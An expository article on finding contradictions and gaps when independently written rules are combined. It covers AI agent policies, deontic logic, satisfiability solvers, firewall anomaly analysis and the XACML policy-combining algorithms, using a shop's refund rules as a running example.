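# Detecting gaps and contradictions when independently written agent policies are combined

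## What counts as a contradiction or a gap between agent policies?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands, looking up a customer's order or issuing a refund, and carries them out through tools. An agent policy is a standing set of rules, in plain language or code, for what an agent must, may or must not do. Most agents work under several policies at once, usually written by different people. Lawyers, network engineers and telephone companies have all had to work out what happens when separately written rules apply to the same case, and they define conflict and omission more precisely than people do in everyday speech.

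### Where an agent's rules come from

The business that deploys an agent normally gives it a system prompt, a text that the model reads before anything a user writes. The agent can also receive instructions from other sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a company's IT department can place an instruction file on every machine, a project team can keep another in its code repository, and each developer can add a personal one. The program joins these files together, and none overrides another. If two instructions contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily", according to the documentation. GitHub also gives its Copilot assistant personal, repository and organisation instructions together, but ranks them in that order, with personal instructions first.

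Tool developers can also write rules for agents. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the developer of a tool server can write standing instructions that may end up in the agent's system prompt. One sample instruction for a database server requires the agent to save exported data with a tool from a different server, so one developer's rules can govern the use of another's product. Users can also extend an agent by installing skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts. According to Agent Skills, the site of the open standard, an agent at first loads only each skill's name and description, and reads the full text when a task matches. The policies in force can therefore change from task to task. Twenty installed skills allow more than a million different combinations, and nobody will have read most of them side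 by side. Some businesses also run a judge model, a language model that reads a policy and decides whether a request or action complies with it. The judge's criteria are another text, written by a different author.

These authors are mostly strangers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a survey of 6,309 skills on two marketplaces, counts 2,392 publishers, and the median publisher had contributed a single skill. Large companies also publish collections, and *@skills* (2026) lists 138 skills from Amazon's cloud division, 92 from Google and 70 from the search company Elastic. None of these authors can know the system prompt of every business that will install their work. Sharing an employer doesn't prevent conflicts either. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation's documents become inconsistent when different people revise them at different times, and *Arbiter* (Mason,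 2026) found direct contradictions inside the system prompt of a single coding agent. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied skills one at a time, which works well for finding a defective skill but poorly for finding two sound skills that clash.

### Four rules from four teams

Suppose a shop runs a support agent in its chat window, and four of its teams have each contributed a rule.

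1. Refunds over $500 need approval from a manager who has read the customer's record.
2. A complaint about a faulty item must end in a full refund in the same conversation.
3. Only support staff, which excludes managers, may read customer records.
4. No refunds after 10 p.m.

Each policy has an obvious purpose. Finance wants a second person to check large sums, customer service wants to close complaints quickly, the privacy team wants few people to have access to the records, and the fraud team doesn't want money to go out while its analysts are off duty.

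A rule is one obligation (a required action), permission or prohibition, together with the conditions under which it applies. Its scope is the set of situations that meet those conditions. Rule 2 is an obligation that covers every complaint about a faulty item, at any hour and any price, and rule 4 is a prohibition that covers everything after 10 p.m. Rule 1 only forbids paying large refunds without a manager's approval. It does not give permission to pay them once a manager agrees, though it is easy to read that way.

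At 11 p.m. a customer writes that the $40 kettle she bought last week does not heat. Rule 2 requires the agent to refund her before the conversation ends, and rule 4 forbids it to refund anyone. If it pays, it breaks rule 4. If it declines, or promises the money for the morning, it breaks rule 2. This is a contradiction: a situation within the scope of several rules in which no course of action satisfies them all. The kettle at eleven o'clock is a witness, a concrete situation that brings the conflicting rules into force together. (Rules 1, 2 and 3 also collide, over an expensive faulty item, though no two of those three do.)

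Under this definition, two differing policies contradict each other only if both can apply to the same case. Sami and colleagues give the example of a leave policy for a university's faculty and a stricter one for its temporary staff. No employee falls under both, so there is no contradiction. In *SkillFusion*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pair of spreadsheet skills. One recommends an add-on library for editing workbooks, and the other prescribes only standard tools for auditing them. This is a sensible division of labour, but it would look like a contradiction if the words about editing and auditing were left out.

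Whether two rules contradict each other can also depend on facts that neither rule states. Rule 4 does not say when the night ban ends. If it ends at midnight, the agent could keep the kettle's owner chatting for an hour and then pay her in the same conversation without breaking either rule. The rules contradict each other only if the ban outlasts the chat, as the fraud team surely intended, and a machine can find the contradiction only if someone writes that assumption down.

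### The definitions as sets

For a situation *s*, let *R(s)* be the set of actions that the rules in force require, *F(s)* the set they forbid, and *P(s)* the set they expressly permit. Let a course of action *c* be any set of actions that the agent could really carry out together in *s*. It complies with the rules when it includes everything required and nothing forbidden:

*R(s)* ⊆ *c* and *F(s)* ∩ *c* = ∅

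The rules contradict each other at *s* when no available *c* passes this test. The simplest case is an action that belongs to both *R(s)* and *F(s)*, like the full refund at 11 p.m. But rules can also contradict each other when none of them prohibits anything. GitHub's documentation gives "Always respond in Spanish" as a sample instruction for an organisation and "Always respond in Portuguese" as one for an individual. If both are in force, *F(s)* is empty, but *R(s)* contains two actions that one ordinary reply cannot combine.

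Two rules can also conflict without matching in wording. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) builds on the legal philosopher Alf Ross and sorts conflicts by whether the two behaviours are equivalent, one entails the other, or they merely intersect. Rules 2 and 4 conflict by entailment, since paying a full refund entails paying a refund. The direction of the entailment matters, because if rule 2 had required some refund and rule 4 had forbidden only full ones, the agent could have paid half and satisfied both. Comparing keywords would hardly distinguish this second pair of rules from the first.

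The test for compliance does not use *P(s)*, and definitions in the literature differ on whether a permission can conflict with a prohibition. Suppose a fifth rule permits refunds at any hour. An agent that pays nothing at 11 p.m. complies with both this rule and rule 4, because nobody has to use a permission. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019), a study of contracts, nevertheless follows a legal scholar who counts it as a conflict when one norm permits an act and another prohibits it. Sami and colleagues include such pairs in their test data, although their own definition, read strictly, excludes them. The wider definition makes sense for software whose only job is to answer each request with allow or deny, because the two rules lead to opposite answers when a customer requests a refund at 11 p.m.

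### Gaps

A gap is a situation in which the policies in force do not determine what the agent should do. The agent faces a choice about an action that belongs to none of *R(s)*, *F(s)* and *P(s)*. For example, a customer returns a coat at three in the afternoon. The coat has no defects, but she no longer likes it and asks for store credit, which the agent's payment tool can issue. None of the four rules requires, forbids or permits store credit, so nobody could show from the text that the agent was wrong to grant the request or to refuse it.

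Ratti and Rodríguez's *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems* distinguishes negative permission, where no norm prohibits an act, from positive permission, where some norm permits it. The two coincide only if the system is both consistent and complete about that act. Store credit has only negative permission, because the shop's rules neither prohibit nor permit it. An agent that treats whatever no rule forbids as allowed is therefore adding a fifth rule to the shop's policies. So is an agent that follows the opposite convention, default deny, and refuses whatever no rule permits. Either convention would settle the coat case without establishing whether the shop wants to give store credit.

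The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed a systematic method for finding gaps. *Legal Indeterminacy* (Navarro and Rodríguez, 2014) summarises it with a case from Argentine law about when someone must return a house that he acquired from a person who did not own it. The method is to fix an action, list the possible situations, and determine the action's status under the norms in each one. For the shop, if we consider only items under $500 so that rule 1 doesn't apply, two yes-or-no properties give four situations.

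| Situation | Full refund | Store credit |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty item, 3 p.m. | Rule 2 requires it | No rule |
| Faulty item, 11 p.m. | Rule 2 requires it, rule 4 forbids it | No rule |
| Working item, 3 p.m. | No rule | No rule |
| Working item, 11 p.m. | Rule 4 forbids it | No rule |

In the third row, none of the rules settles whether a customer who has simply changed her mind can have a refund, even though three of the four concern refunds. The table also supports Ratti and Rodríguez's remark that consistency and completeness have to be judged case by case. On refunds, the same rules are consistent and complete in two rows, contradictory in one and incomplete in another.

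Policies can also have gaps when their rules cover each action individually but not in combination. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined an airline policy from a benchmark for agents. The policy forbids changing a basic-economy flight but allows cancelling a booking and making a new one as separate steps. It doesn't specify whether an agent may combine these steps to achieve the same effect as a change, so a competent agent could justify either doing so or refusing.

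### Redundancy and composition

A rule is redundant if deleting it would not change *R(s)*, *F(s)* or *P(s)* in any situation. For example, "No refunds on gift cards after 10 p.m." would add nothing to rule 4. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses an automated theorem prover to look for such rules. It tests whether the other rules are inconsistent with the denial of the rule in question, which would mean they already imply it. A redundant rule does no harm beyond lengthening the text until someone edits the policy. Mason found that one agent's prompt stated the requirement to read a file before changing it in three places, each worded slightly differently. Someone who amends one copy may not know about the other two.

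Composition means applying several policies to the same agent at the same time. On the simplest reading, *R(s)* for the whole is the union of what each policy requires, and *F(s)* and *P(s)* are combined the same way. Because these sets can only grow, adding a policy can create a contradiction but never remove one. To resolve the clash over the kettle, someone has to amend an existing rule, for instance by exempting faulty items from rule 4, or decide which rule takes priority. An added policy can fill gaps, and it cannot open new ones as long as the agent's abilities stay the same. Skills often change those abilities, though. A payment company's skill might include a script for issuing store credit that none of the shop's four teams knew about.

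### What a satisfiability solver does

A table works for two properties but is impractical for thirty, which allow more than a billion situations. A satisfiability solver is a program that decides whether any situation meets a given set of logical conditions, and returns one if it exists. Given the conditions "the item is faulty or it is after 10 p.m." and "the item is not faulty", it returns a situation with a working item after 10 p.m. If "it is not after 10 p.m." is added, it reports that no situation fits. That result covers every combination, including those nobody thought to test. The solver typically guesses the answer to one yes-or-no question and works out which other answers follow. When it reaches an impossibility, it discards every combination that shares the guesses responsible, so it doesn't have to try combinations one at a time.

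A good deal depends on what one asks it. Write rule 2 as "if the item is faulty, refund" and rule 4 as "if it is after 10 p.m., do not refund", ask whether both can hold, and the solver answers yes at once: let the item be in working order. Ratti and Rodríguez explain the logic. "If *p* then *q*" and "if *p* then not *q*" do not contradict each other; together they amount to "not *p*". The shop's two rules likewise amount to the statement that nobody ever reports a faulty item after ten, which the shop is in no position to guarantee. The right question is whether a situation exists in which both rules apply and their demands clash. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, put it to a solver as the formula

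*φ₁* ∧ *φ₂* ∧ *κ*

where *φ₁* and *φ₂* are the conditions under which the two rules apply and *κ* states that their demands are incompatible. For rules 2 and 4 the solver would return "faulty: yes; after 10 p.m.: yes", and from there it is a short step to the kettle.

### Contradictions in the text and failures in behaviour

A contradiction between policies may go unnoticed for years if nobody complains at night. When somebody does, the agent has to act, but refunding the kettle breaks rule 4 and refusing breaks rule 2. Offering half the price as a goodwill gesture breaks both, because it is not a full refund and it is still after ten.

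Yan and colleagues sorted the behaviour of language models in this way, with a further class for replies that comply with both rules. They took rule pairs that their solver had flagged in six public prompts and built concrete requests to trigger both rules. In 13,335 trials, both rules applied and a judge could assess compliance with each. The models satisfied both rules in 35.4% of these trials. A true contradiction would make that impossible, so at least some of the flagged pairs conflicted only in the solver's simplified version, perhaps because the original text implied an exception that the translation lost. The models broke at least one rule in the other 64.6%, but the conflict may not have been the cause, because agents also break compatible rules and the experiment did not test compatible pairs for comparison. GitHub, for example, warns that Copilot may not follow the same instructions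 in the same way every time.

A policy's owner therefore cannot infer a contradiction from an agent's mistakes, or rule one out because the agent seems to work well. The agent is also unlikely to point out a contradiction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 openly available models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. The kettle case would most likely look like an ordinary refund or refusal in the shop's chat logs.

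## How are conflicting and unreachable rules found in firewalls?

A firewall is a device or program at the border of a computer network that decides which traffic may cross. Data travels in small labelled units called packets. When two rules conflict over a packet, the firewall still lets it through or drops it, and the firewall's owner sees no sign of the conflict. Network engineers have therefore spent more than twenty years developing ways to find conflicts by examining the rules before any traffic arrives. These methods depend heavily on firewall rules being far simpler than a refund policy.

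### How a firewall applies its rules

A firewall rule has conditions, an action (accept or deny) and a position in a list. The conditions usually apply to five fields in the packet's header: the protocol (most commonly TCP or UDP), the source address and port, and the destination address and port. An address such as 10.1.1.7 identifies a machine, and a port number identifies a service on it, such as 80 for web pages or 25 for email. An asterisk stands for any value, so 10.1.1.* covers the 256 addresses from 10.1.1.0 to 10.1.1.255.

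Most firewalls go down the list and apply the first rule whose conditions match the packet. Later rules have no effect on that packet, even if they match it too. First match is a simple combining algorithm, a fixed procedure that turns the verdicts of several rules into one decision. Because it always gives the firewall exactly one action to take, the kind of contradiction that the shop's agent faced over the kettle never arises.

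It can still do the wrong thing. Yuan, Mai and colleagues, in *FIREMAN*, which describes a checking tool from 2006, give this example:

```
1. accept  TCP  from 192.168.*.*  to anywhere
2. deny    TCP  from 192.168.1.*  to anywhere, port 3127
```

Rule 2 is meant to block port 3127, which the MyDoom worm opened as a back door on infected machines. The rule is correct on its own, but it never blocks anything because rule 1 has already accepted every TCP packet from these machines.

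### Five relations and four anomalies

The standard classification of such mistakes comes from Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed. In its full form, by Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, it starts by ignoring the actions and comparing two rules field by field. A field in one rule can be equal to the same field in the other, narrower, wider, or have nothing in common with it. If two ranges overlap only partly, such as ports 1–100 and ports 50–150, the method first cuts them into pieces that don't. Any two rules then stand in exactly one of five relations:

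- Completely disjoint: the rules have nothing in common in any field.
- Partially disjoint: they have something in common in some fields and nothing in at least one.
- Exactly matching: every field is equal.
- Inclusively matching: every field of one rule is equal to or narrower than the other's, and at least one is narrower.
- Correlated: each rule is narrower than the other in some field.

No packet can match both rules in the two disjoint cases, so only the last three relations can cause problems. Whether they do depends on the rules' actions and order. Al-Shaer and Hamed define four such problems, called anomalies. The examples come from Lorenz's *Paper Discussion* (2014), which compares firewall checkers.

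Shadowing means that an earlier rule matches every packet that a later rule matches and takes the opposite action. The later rule is unreachable.

```
1. deny    TCP  from 1.2.3.4           to anywhere
2. accept  TCP  from 1.2.3.4, port 80  to anywhere
```

Generalization is the same pair of scopes in the opposite order. The narrow rule comes first, and the wide rule handles whatever is left.

```
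1. deny    TCP  from 140.192.37.20  to anywhere
2. accept  TCP  from 140.192.37.*   to anywhere
```

In a correlation, two correlated rules have different actions, and their order decides the packets that match both.

```
1. deny    TCP  from 140.192.37.20  to anywhere
2. accept  TCP  from anywhere       to 161.120.33.40, port 80
```

With the rules in this order, the machine 140.192.37.20 cannot reach the web server at 161.120.33.40. If the two rules were swapped, it could reach the server. The shop's duty to refund faulty items and its ban on refunds after 10 p.m. overlap in the same way, since the duty covers more hours and the ban covers more items. A firewall would have resolved the kettle case by applying whichever rule came first.

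Redundancy means the same as it did for the shop's rules.

```
1. accept  TCP  from 140.192.37.*  to 161.120.33.40, port 53
2. accept  TCP  from anywhere      to 161.120.33.40, port 53
```

Rule 1 can be removed only if no rule between the two denies any of its packets. Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing and redundancy as errors and the other two anomalies as warnings. They also add a fifth anomaly, irrelevance, for a rule about traffic that never passes through the firewall.

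### Comparing rules two at a time

Their tool, the Firewall Policy Advisor, finds these anomalies by comparing pairs of rules. It compares one field at a time, updating the relation of the later rule to the earlier one. In the correlation example, the protocol is TCP in both rules, so they start as an exact match. The later rule has the wider source address, which changes the relation to "superset". The source ports are equal, so the relation stays the same. The destination address is narrower in the later rule, so neither rule contains the other and the relation becomes "correlated". The destination port doesn't change this. Finally, the tool finds that the rules' actions differ and reports a correlation. If the rules had no overlap in even one field, it would have dropped the pair as disjoint.

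According to Lorenz, comparing two rules takes a fixed amount of time because the number of fields is fixed, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules. Ninety rules make 4,005 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. A computer can still compare them quickly. On a 400 MHz processor, the Policy Advisor took at most about 240 milliseconds for 90 rules.

### When two rules together shadow a third

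The weakness of pairwise comparison is that some anomalies do not belong to any pair. A simplified version of an example from Yuan and colleagues has three rules:

```
1. deny    TCP  from 10.1.1.0–127    to anywhere
2. deny    TCP  from 10.1.1.128–255  to anywhere
3. accept  TCP  from 10.1.1.0–255    to anywhere
```

Rule 1 denies the lower half of the address range, rule 2 denies the upper half, and rule 3 accepts the whole range, so no packet ever reaches rule 3. A check that compares rules in pairs reports a generalization, meaning a narrow rule before a wide one, for rules 1 and 3 and again for rules 2 and 3. The administrator gets two mild warnings about what look like ordinary exceptions, but no warning that rule 3 can never match a packet.

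Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro (2019), in *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components*, criticise the Policy Advisor for missing such cases. Their remedy is to subtract from each rule whatever the earlier rules already cover. If nothing is left, the rule is unreachable. The rules that remain never overlap, so their order no longer matters. The drawback is that cutting a piece out of a rule can leave several fragments, each of which then needs its own rule. By their count, *n* rules with *p* fields can grow in the worst case to

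1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹

rules, which for ten rules with five fields is about 2.4 million. In their experiments they were always very far from this, mainly because only source and destination addresses tend to overlap in complicated ways.

FIREMAN avoids rewriting the rules. It goes through the list once and keeps track of three sets of packets: *A*, which earlier rules have accepted, *D*, which they have denied, and *U*, which are still undecided. At the start *U* contains every possible packet. Let *M* be the set of packets that match the next rule, and suppose the rule's action is accept. The tool checks

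- whether *M* ⊆ *U*, in which case the rule decides all its packets and overlaps with nothing before it;
- whether *M* ∩ *U* = ∅, in which case the rule never applies, and is shadowed if *M* ⊆ *D*.

If only part of *M* is still undecided, the tool checks for correlations, generalizations and redundant rules. It then moves *M* ∩ *U* from *U* to *A* and goes on to the next rule. It handles deny rules the same way, with *A* and *D* swapped.

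In the three-rule example, rule 1 moves TCP packets from the lower half of the range into *D*, and rule 2 moves those from the upper half. When FIREMAN reaches rule 3, *U* no longer contains any TCP packets from 10.1.1.*, and all the packets that match the rule are in *D*, so it reports that rule 3 is shadowed. FIREMAN compares each rule with the combined effect of all the rules before it, so it can detect shadowing however many earlier rules it takes to match all the rule's packets.

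These sets are too large to store as lists, because the five fields total 104 bits and allow about 2 × 10³¹ different packets. FIREMAN instead represents each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about single bits that merges identical branches. For example, a chart of eight questions can represent the nearly 17 million addresses that begin with 128. Lorenz warns that such a diagram can grow exponentially in the worst case. On rule lists that Yuan and colleagues generated for testing, however, FIREMAN's running time rose in proportion to the number of rules, and a list of 800 rules took less than three seconds.

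A satisfiability solver can also check whether rule 3 is reachable. It searches for a packet that matches rule 3 and no earlier rule, and if none exists, rule 3 is unreachable.

### Splitting traffic into segments

An administrator who finds an unreachable rule will want to know which other rules make it unreachable. FIREMAN does not identify them precisely, according to *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2012). The paper's own tool, FAME, divides the traffic covered by the rules into segments, so that all packets in a segment match the same rules. It builds these segments by adding the rules one by one. If a new rule covers only part of an existing segment, FAME splits that segment into the traffic the rule matches and the traffic it doesn't. Any traffic the new rule covers that is not already in a segment becomes a new segment.

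The three rules above produce two segments. The lower half of the address range matches rules 1 and 3, and the upper half matches rules 2 and 3. Both segments are in conflict because their rules have different actions. The segments also show that rule 3 is unreachable, because rule 1 comes before it in the lower half and rule 2 comes before it in the upper half. The table of refund situations in the previous section works the same way. Its segment for a faulty item at 11 p.m. matches both the refund duty and the night ban.

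FAME also helps resolve conflicts. It first uses a risk score for the machines concerned to choose the right action for each conflicting segment. It denies traffic where the risk is high, accepts it where the risk is low, and leaves the cases in between to the administrator. It then looks for an order of the rules in which the first match gives the right action in as many segments as possible. There may be no order that works for all of them, because moving a rule to fix one segment can break another. Trying every order also quickly becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. One policy had a group of 18 interdependent rules, which have more than six million billion possible orders, so for large groups FAME looks for a good order that may not be the best.

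In tests on real policies, mostly from university networks, the existing rule order gave the desired action in 63% of conflicts on average, and FAME's order did so in 92%. The desired action often came from FAME's own risk thresholds, so the 37% of conflicts where the existing order did not give it were not necessarily administrators' mistakes. The redundancy results do not depend on those thresholds. FAME found that 6.5% of all rules were redundant, while pairwise comparison found only 3.8%.

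In *Atomizing Firewall Policies for Anomaly Analysis and Resolution*, Bringhenti, Bussa and colleagues (2025) remove the remaining conflicts by replacing the original rules. They divide the traffic into classes that don't overlap and write a new rule for each, so a decision about one class cannot affect another. Somebody still has to make those decisions, either class by class or with a general instruction such as "deny wins".

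### Firewalls with different administrators

So far all the rules have been in one list, which a single administrator could in principle read from top to bottom. Large organisations have several firewalls, and different people often write the rules for their own parts of the network. This is the closest case in firewall research to independently written agent policies. Each list may be free of anomalies, but a packet that has to cross several firewalls gets through only if all of them accept it. If *A₁* and *A₂* are the sets of packets that two firewalls accept, the packets that pass both are *A₁* ∩ *A₂*.

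Al-Shaer and colleagues extend their classification to this case. They call the firewall nearer the sender "upstream" and the other "downstream". If the upstream firewall denies traffic that the downstream one accepts, the upstream rule shadows the downstream rule, and users cannot connect to a service that the downstream administrator has allowed. In the opposite case, which they call spuriousness, unwanted traffic crosses part of the network before the downstream firewall stops it, and could be used to attack the machines between the two firewalls. If both firewalls deny the same traffic, the downstream rule is redundant.

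Correlated rules in upstream and downstream firewalls are an anomaly even when they have the same action. Suppose the upstream administrator accepts web traffic from one business partner to any server, and the downstream administrator accepts web traffic from anyone to a single server. Together, the firewalls accept only web traffic from that partner to that server, a restriction that neither administrator wrote or would expect.

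Whether a packet is blocked can also depend on its route. Yuan and colleagues describe a network with two outer firewalls, W and X, and two inner ones, Y and Z. Only W and Z have a rule against certain packets. The rule stops those packets if they go through W and then Y, or through X and then Z, but they can still get in through X and then Y. Networks change their routes when a link fails or becomes busy, so the hole may be open only some of the time, and testing could easily miss it. FIREMAN assumes that packets can take any route that the wiring allows. The number of routes rises steeply with the number of firewalls, and for 20 firewalls with five connections each, the check took up to 20 minutes.

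This analysis requires every rule list and a map of the network. Yuan and colleagues had trouble getting even a few real lists because organisations treat them as sensitive.

Independent authors can also help find errors. In a talk listed in Texas State University's *Department of Computer Science Seminars* (2004), the speaker proposed giving the same requirements to several teams, having each design the firewall alone, and then computing every difference between the designs. This works only when the teams are trying to write the same policy, which finance and customer service were not.

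### What the tools found in rules written by people

Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy, once for a single firewall and once for a network with three. They then calculated the anomalies as a share of all the rules.

| Experience | One firewall (about 40 rules) | Three firewalls (about 90 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
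| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

Even the experts made more than twice as many anomalies per rule with three firewalls as with one. However, each participant wrote all three lists, so the experiment shows how hard it is for one person to coordinate several lists but doesn't measure how much worse the problem gets when strangers write them. Redundant rules were also common at every level of experience, and removing them would not have changed any verdict.

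Anomalies are common in working firewalls too, but their number varies considerably. In *Fast and Scalable Method for Resolving Anomalies in Firewall Policies*, Gobjuka and Ahmat examined five firewalls with between 107 and more than 1,300 rules. On average, each rule was correlated with 1.4 to 3.8 others, depending on the firewall. Yuan and colleagues checked three real configurations totaling 379 rules and found 16 correlations and generalizations, all in one list, and no shadowed rules.

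Those 16 warnings came from nine rules. The first four accept a kind of diagnostic message to four particular machines, the next four deny two forms of it to the networks that contain those machines, and the last accepts all the rest. Yuan and colleagues concluded that probably nothing was wrong. An administrator had expressed a slightly complicated policy compactly, by writing the exceptions first, then the prohibitions, then a general permission.

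### Harmless anomalies and hidden gaps

An anomaly is therefore a reason to check a rule, which often turns out to be deliberate. Lorenz notes that an administrator may put a redundant rule near the top of a list so that the firewall handles very common traffic quickly. If two firewalls deny the same packets, one still gives some protection when an attacker gets past the other. Yuan and colleagues prove that FIREMAN finds every misconfiguration that fits their definitions and reports nothing else, but a deliberate exception can fit the same definition as a careless one. For this reason, Al-Shaer and colleagues designed the Policy Advisor to alert the administrator without changing the rules.

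Gaps receive much less attention in this research because firewalls can close them simply, with a default that applies after the last rule to every packet still undecided. Cisco's firewalls deny these packets by default, and on Linux the administrator chooses the default. In FIREMAN's terms, the default empties *U*, so no gap can remain. A final "deny everything" rule is also a generalization of every accept rule before it, so the most widely recommended way to end a list would trigger a warning for each of those accept rules.

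As with the shop's store credit, the default settles the case whether or not anyone thought about it. If an administrator forgets to accept a new service, the firewall treats its traffic like traffic that somebody meant to block. FIREMAN computes the packets that reach the default, since they are whatever is left in *U* after the last written rule, but it cannot identify which of them somebody overlooked.

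Rules can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. One administrator in Yuan and colleagues' sample had commented in the file about wanting to block all addresses that nobody could legitimately be using, but the rules blocked only three well-known groups of such addresses and let others through. The rules contained no inconsistencies, and FIREMAN found the mistake only because the researchers had given it a separate list of traffic that a firewall should refuse.

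### What the analysis depends on

These tools can make claims about every possible packet because firewall rules meet four conditions.

The first is that the fields are finite and known in advance. A rule can refer only to a few numbers in the packet header, so a program can represent all the cases. By contrast, the shop's refund duty applies to "a complaint about a faulty item", and no field in a customer's message records whether the message is such a complaint.

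Matching is also exact. The address 10.1.1.7 lies in the range 10.1.1.0–127, and any two programs that check this will get the same result. If their results could differ, it would be unclear what belongs to *M*, and the test *M* ∩ *U* = ∅ would have no definite answer.

Firewall analysis also depends on rules having a fixed order. Shadowing and generalization differ only in which rule comes first, so a tool cannot tell them apart without knowing the order the firewall will use. Claude Code's instruction files have no such order, so neither term would have a clear meaning for them.

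Finally, each rule means the same thing regardless of the rules around it. The tools work out *M* from the text of one rule and then combine it with the others, which would fail if a neighbouring rule could change what the text meant. Some firewalls do not fully meet this condition. A stateful firewall remembers open connections and lets their packets through without checking the list again, and according to UC Davis' *Modeling, Validation, and Optimization of Distributed Firewalls*, the published version of FIREMAN cannot handle this. The problem is much more common in ordinary prose. If someone adds the heading "During the holiday season" above the shop's ban on late refunds, the ban no longer applies in March, even though its wording is the same.

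## How do policy languages decide when rules disagree?

A firewall's rules have one order, and usually one administrator can change it. Access-control languages serve whole organisations, where many people write rules about who may read, change or delete which data. Because these rules may conflict, someone chooses a combining algorithm in advance, and a program applies it whenever the rules give different answers.

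The best-known of these languages is XACML. Its current standard, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), published by the computing standards consortium OASIS, lists information systems, human resources, legal and finance as departments that may each manage part of a company's security policy. It also gives a privacy example in which a person sets some of the conditions for disclosing her data and the company holding the data sets others. Both policies then apply to a request to see the data, and the system has to combine them into a single answer.

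### Four outcomes

An XACML rule has a target, which fixes the people, data and actions it covers. It can have a further condition, and it has an effect, which is either permit or deny. Rules make up a policy, policies make up a policy set, and each policy and policy set names its own combining algorithm. One program, the decision point, works out the answer to a request, and another, the enforcement point, carries it out. The decision point has four possible answers:

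- Permit: the policy covers the request and allows it.
- Deny: the policy covers the request and refuses it.
- Not applicable: nothing in the policy covers the request.
- Indeterminate: the decision point can't reach a decision, for example because a database is down or a necessary fact is missing.

If the whole policy set returns "not applicable" for a request, there is a gap. OASIS strongly recommends treating this result as a deny, but many web servers treat it as a permit. That is risky because the same web address can be written in several ways. A rule that blocks one spelling may not match another, and the server then permits the request because no rule covers it.

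Differences in vocabulary between departments can have the same effect. Suppose everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. If the department merges with one that calls its secretaries "administrative assistants", the new assistants can change the code. According to the standard, such problems are easy to avoid when one person administers all the policies, but need explicit precautions when several people do.

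### One request, four algorithms

XACML has four basic combining algorithms. Deny-overrides returns deny if any policy does, and permit-overrides does the same for permit. First-applicable checks the policies in order and returns the first result other than "not applicable", as most firewalls do. Only-one-applicable returns a policy's result if exactly one policy covers the request, and "indeterminate" if several do.

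The table shows the results for two policies. It leaves out "not applicable" because when one policy gives that answer, all four algorithms return the other policy's answer.

| First policy | Second policy | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| permit | permit | permit | permit | permit | indeterminate |
| permit | deny | deny | permit | permit | indeterminate |
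| deny | permit | deny | permit | deny | indeterminate |
| deny | deny | deny | deny | deny | indeterminate |
| permit | indeterminate | depends | permit | permit | indeterminate |
| indeterminate | permit | depends | permit | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| deny | indeterminate | deny | depends | deny | indeterminate |
| indeterminate | deny | deny | depends | indeterminate | indeterminate |

In the broken kettle example, the agent asks at 11 p.m. whether it may refund $40. Each of the shop's four teams supplies one policy. An XACML rule can only permit or deny, so customer service has to rewrite its duty to refund faulty items as a permission. Customer service's policy returns permit, and the fraud team's returns deny. Finance's policy covers refunds over $500 and the privacy team's covers reading records, so neither applies.

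Deny-overrides blocks the refund, and permit-overrides allows it. First-applicable allows it if customer service's policy is listed before the fraud team's, and blocks it otherwise. Only-one-applicable returns "indeterminate". The teams' policies are identical in all four cases, so the customer's refund depends on which algorithm was chosen.

Even an "indeterminate" result doesn't necessarily alert anyone, because XACML lets an organisation set its enforcement point to treat every unclear answer as a deny, or every one as a permit. Version 3.0 also has two algorithms, deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, that return only permit or deny. They are convenient at the top of a policy set, but they hide gaps and errors completely. Amazon's newer language, Cedar, removes the choice of algorithm, and any prohibition overrides all permissions.

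### When a policy can't be evaluated

The entries marked "depends" come from a weakness in earlier versions of XACML. Li, Wang and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* that "indeterminate" could mean an error in a rule that would have permitted the request, an error in a rule that would have denied it, or a conflict that the algorithm left unresolved, and that a program receiving this answer had no way to distinguish between them.

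They showed the consequences with an abstract example, which also applies to the shop. A customer returns the kettle at 3 p.m. One policy has a rule that denies refunds after 10 p.m. and another that permits refunds to loyalty scheme members. The first rule doesn't apply, and the second produces an error because the membership database is down. A second policy permits the refund. In XACML 2.0, deny-overrides treated any policy with an error as a deny, so the shop would refuse the refund even though its only rule against refunds didn't apply.

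Li and colleagues propose considering both possibilities. If the customer is a member, both policies permit the refund. If she isn't, the first policy doesn't apply and the second permits it. The result is permit either way, so the error doesn't matter. Version 3.0 follows this reasoning by recording whether an error could have hidden a permit, a deny or either. Under deny-overrides, the result is now still permit if the error could only have hidden another permit, but not if it could have hidden a deny. Permit-overrides works the same way with the roles reversed. The standard still includes the old algorithms, labelled "legacy".

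### Consensus and majority

The four algorithms leave out some ordinary ways of reaching a decision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2009) noted in *Access Control Policy Combining* that XACML 2.0 could not require two policies to both permit a request, and they listed five other strategies it lacked. These strategies give the results below for the kettle refund at two times of day. At 11 p.m., one of the shop's four policies permits the refund, one denies it and two don't apply. At 3 p.m., one permits it and the other three don't apply.

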